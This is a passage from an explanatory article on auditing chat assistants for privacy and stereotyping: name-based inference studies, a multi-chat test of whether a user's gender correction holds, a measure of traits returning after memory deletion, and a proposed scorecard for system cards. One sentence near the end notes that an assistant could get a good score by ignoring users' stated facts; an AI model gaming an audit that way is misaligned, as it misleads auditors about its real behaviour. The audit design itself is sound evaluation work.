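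Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) accept in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* that an answer alone can't show whether the model memorized a fact, inferred it from the name or relied on a base rate. Answers were correct 50 percent of the time for participants who thought their name revealed their background, and 28 percent of the time for the others. For invented people, some models confidently gave default answers, such as "ambidextrous" for handedness.

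Participants didn't consider 87 percent of the outputs a violation of their privacy, but 72 percent of them wanted to be able to correct or erase what the model produced about them. A chat product's memory settings don't offer that, because they control stored entries, not what the model learned in training. The study also shows a weakness of audits that rely on volunteers. People in an earlier survey worried most about their phone number and medical conditions, but fewer than 3 percent of those who used the tool chose to test either.

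A model can associate a name with wealth without acting on that association, as the title of *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) suggests. An auditor who finds such an association still needs a paired test to find out whether the model recommends more expensive hotels to users with that name.

### Planting a correction in a long history

None of these tests shows whether a correction lasts. For that, an auditor can simulate users over many chats. In one design, the auditor creates three sets of accounts, all of which mention knitting several times and then make ordinary requests in Spanish:

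- users who say "I'm a man" in the first chat;
- users who say so only in the tenth chat, after the assistant has had time to form a guess;
- users who never say so.

The correction has taken hold if the second set keeps getting feminine endings as rarely as the first. The third set shows how often the mistake occurs without a correction. The auditor needs many tests, because 20 answers in a row without a mistake are compatible with an error rate of up to 14 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 independent answers without a mistake.

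For deletion, the auditor removes "User is a woman" from some accounts and gives the same later chats to new accounts that never had the entry:

excess return = share of old accounts where the guess comes back − share of new accounts where it appears.

If the guess comes back on 30 percent of the old accounts and appears on 12 percent of the new ones, the 18-point excess suggests that a summary or an old chat still contains the guess. If both figures are 30 percent, nothing seems to have survived the deletion, and the model is making the same guess again from the knitting. The company would fix the first problem in its memory software and the second in the model.

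An auditor can't reproduce two years of use by running forty chats with a simulated user in one afternoon. A product that rewrites its summary of the user in the background may need days to process a correction, so the auditor should spread the chats out and record their dates as well as their number. Simulated users also correct mistakes clearly and on schedule, while many real users never mention the mistakes.

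### A scorecard

An auditor could combine these methods into five measures:

| Measure | On a closed product today | With the company's help |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims per answer | Yes, with new accounts, fixed requests and a checked judge | The rate in everyday chats |
| Calibration by group | Only if the assistant states its confidence | The probabilities the system uses |
| Errors on people who defy the stereotype | Yes, with simulated users or volunteers who state their traits | The rate across all kinds of users |
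| Time until a correction holds | Yes, in answers and visible memory | The time until hidden summaries and the internal user model change |
| Traits that return after deletion | Yes, by comparing old and new accounts | Which stored copy the trait came from |

The second and third measures need different groups, because even a well-calibrated guess that a knitter is a woman is wrong for every man who knits. For gender, an auditor should check calibration within groups such as Spanish speakers or people over 60, and count wrong guesses separately for women, men and non-binary people.

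The auditor should also report how often the assistant uses relevant facts its users have stated, so that it can't get a good score by ignoring them.

Companies could publish these figures in system cards, the reports on testing and risks that accompany new models. OpenAI's name test on GPT-5.6 and its tests of ChatGPT's new memory produce similar figures, but the name test doesn't count wrong guesses about people who don't fit a stereotype, and the memory tests don't cover unsupported claims or deleted traits.
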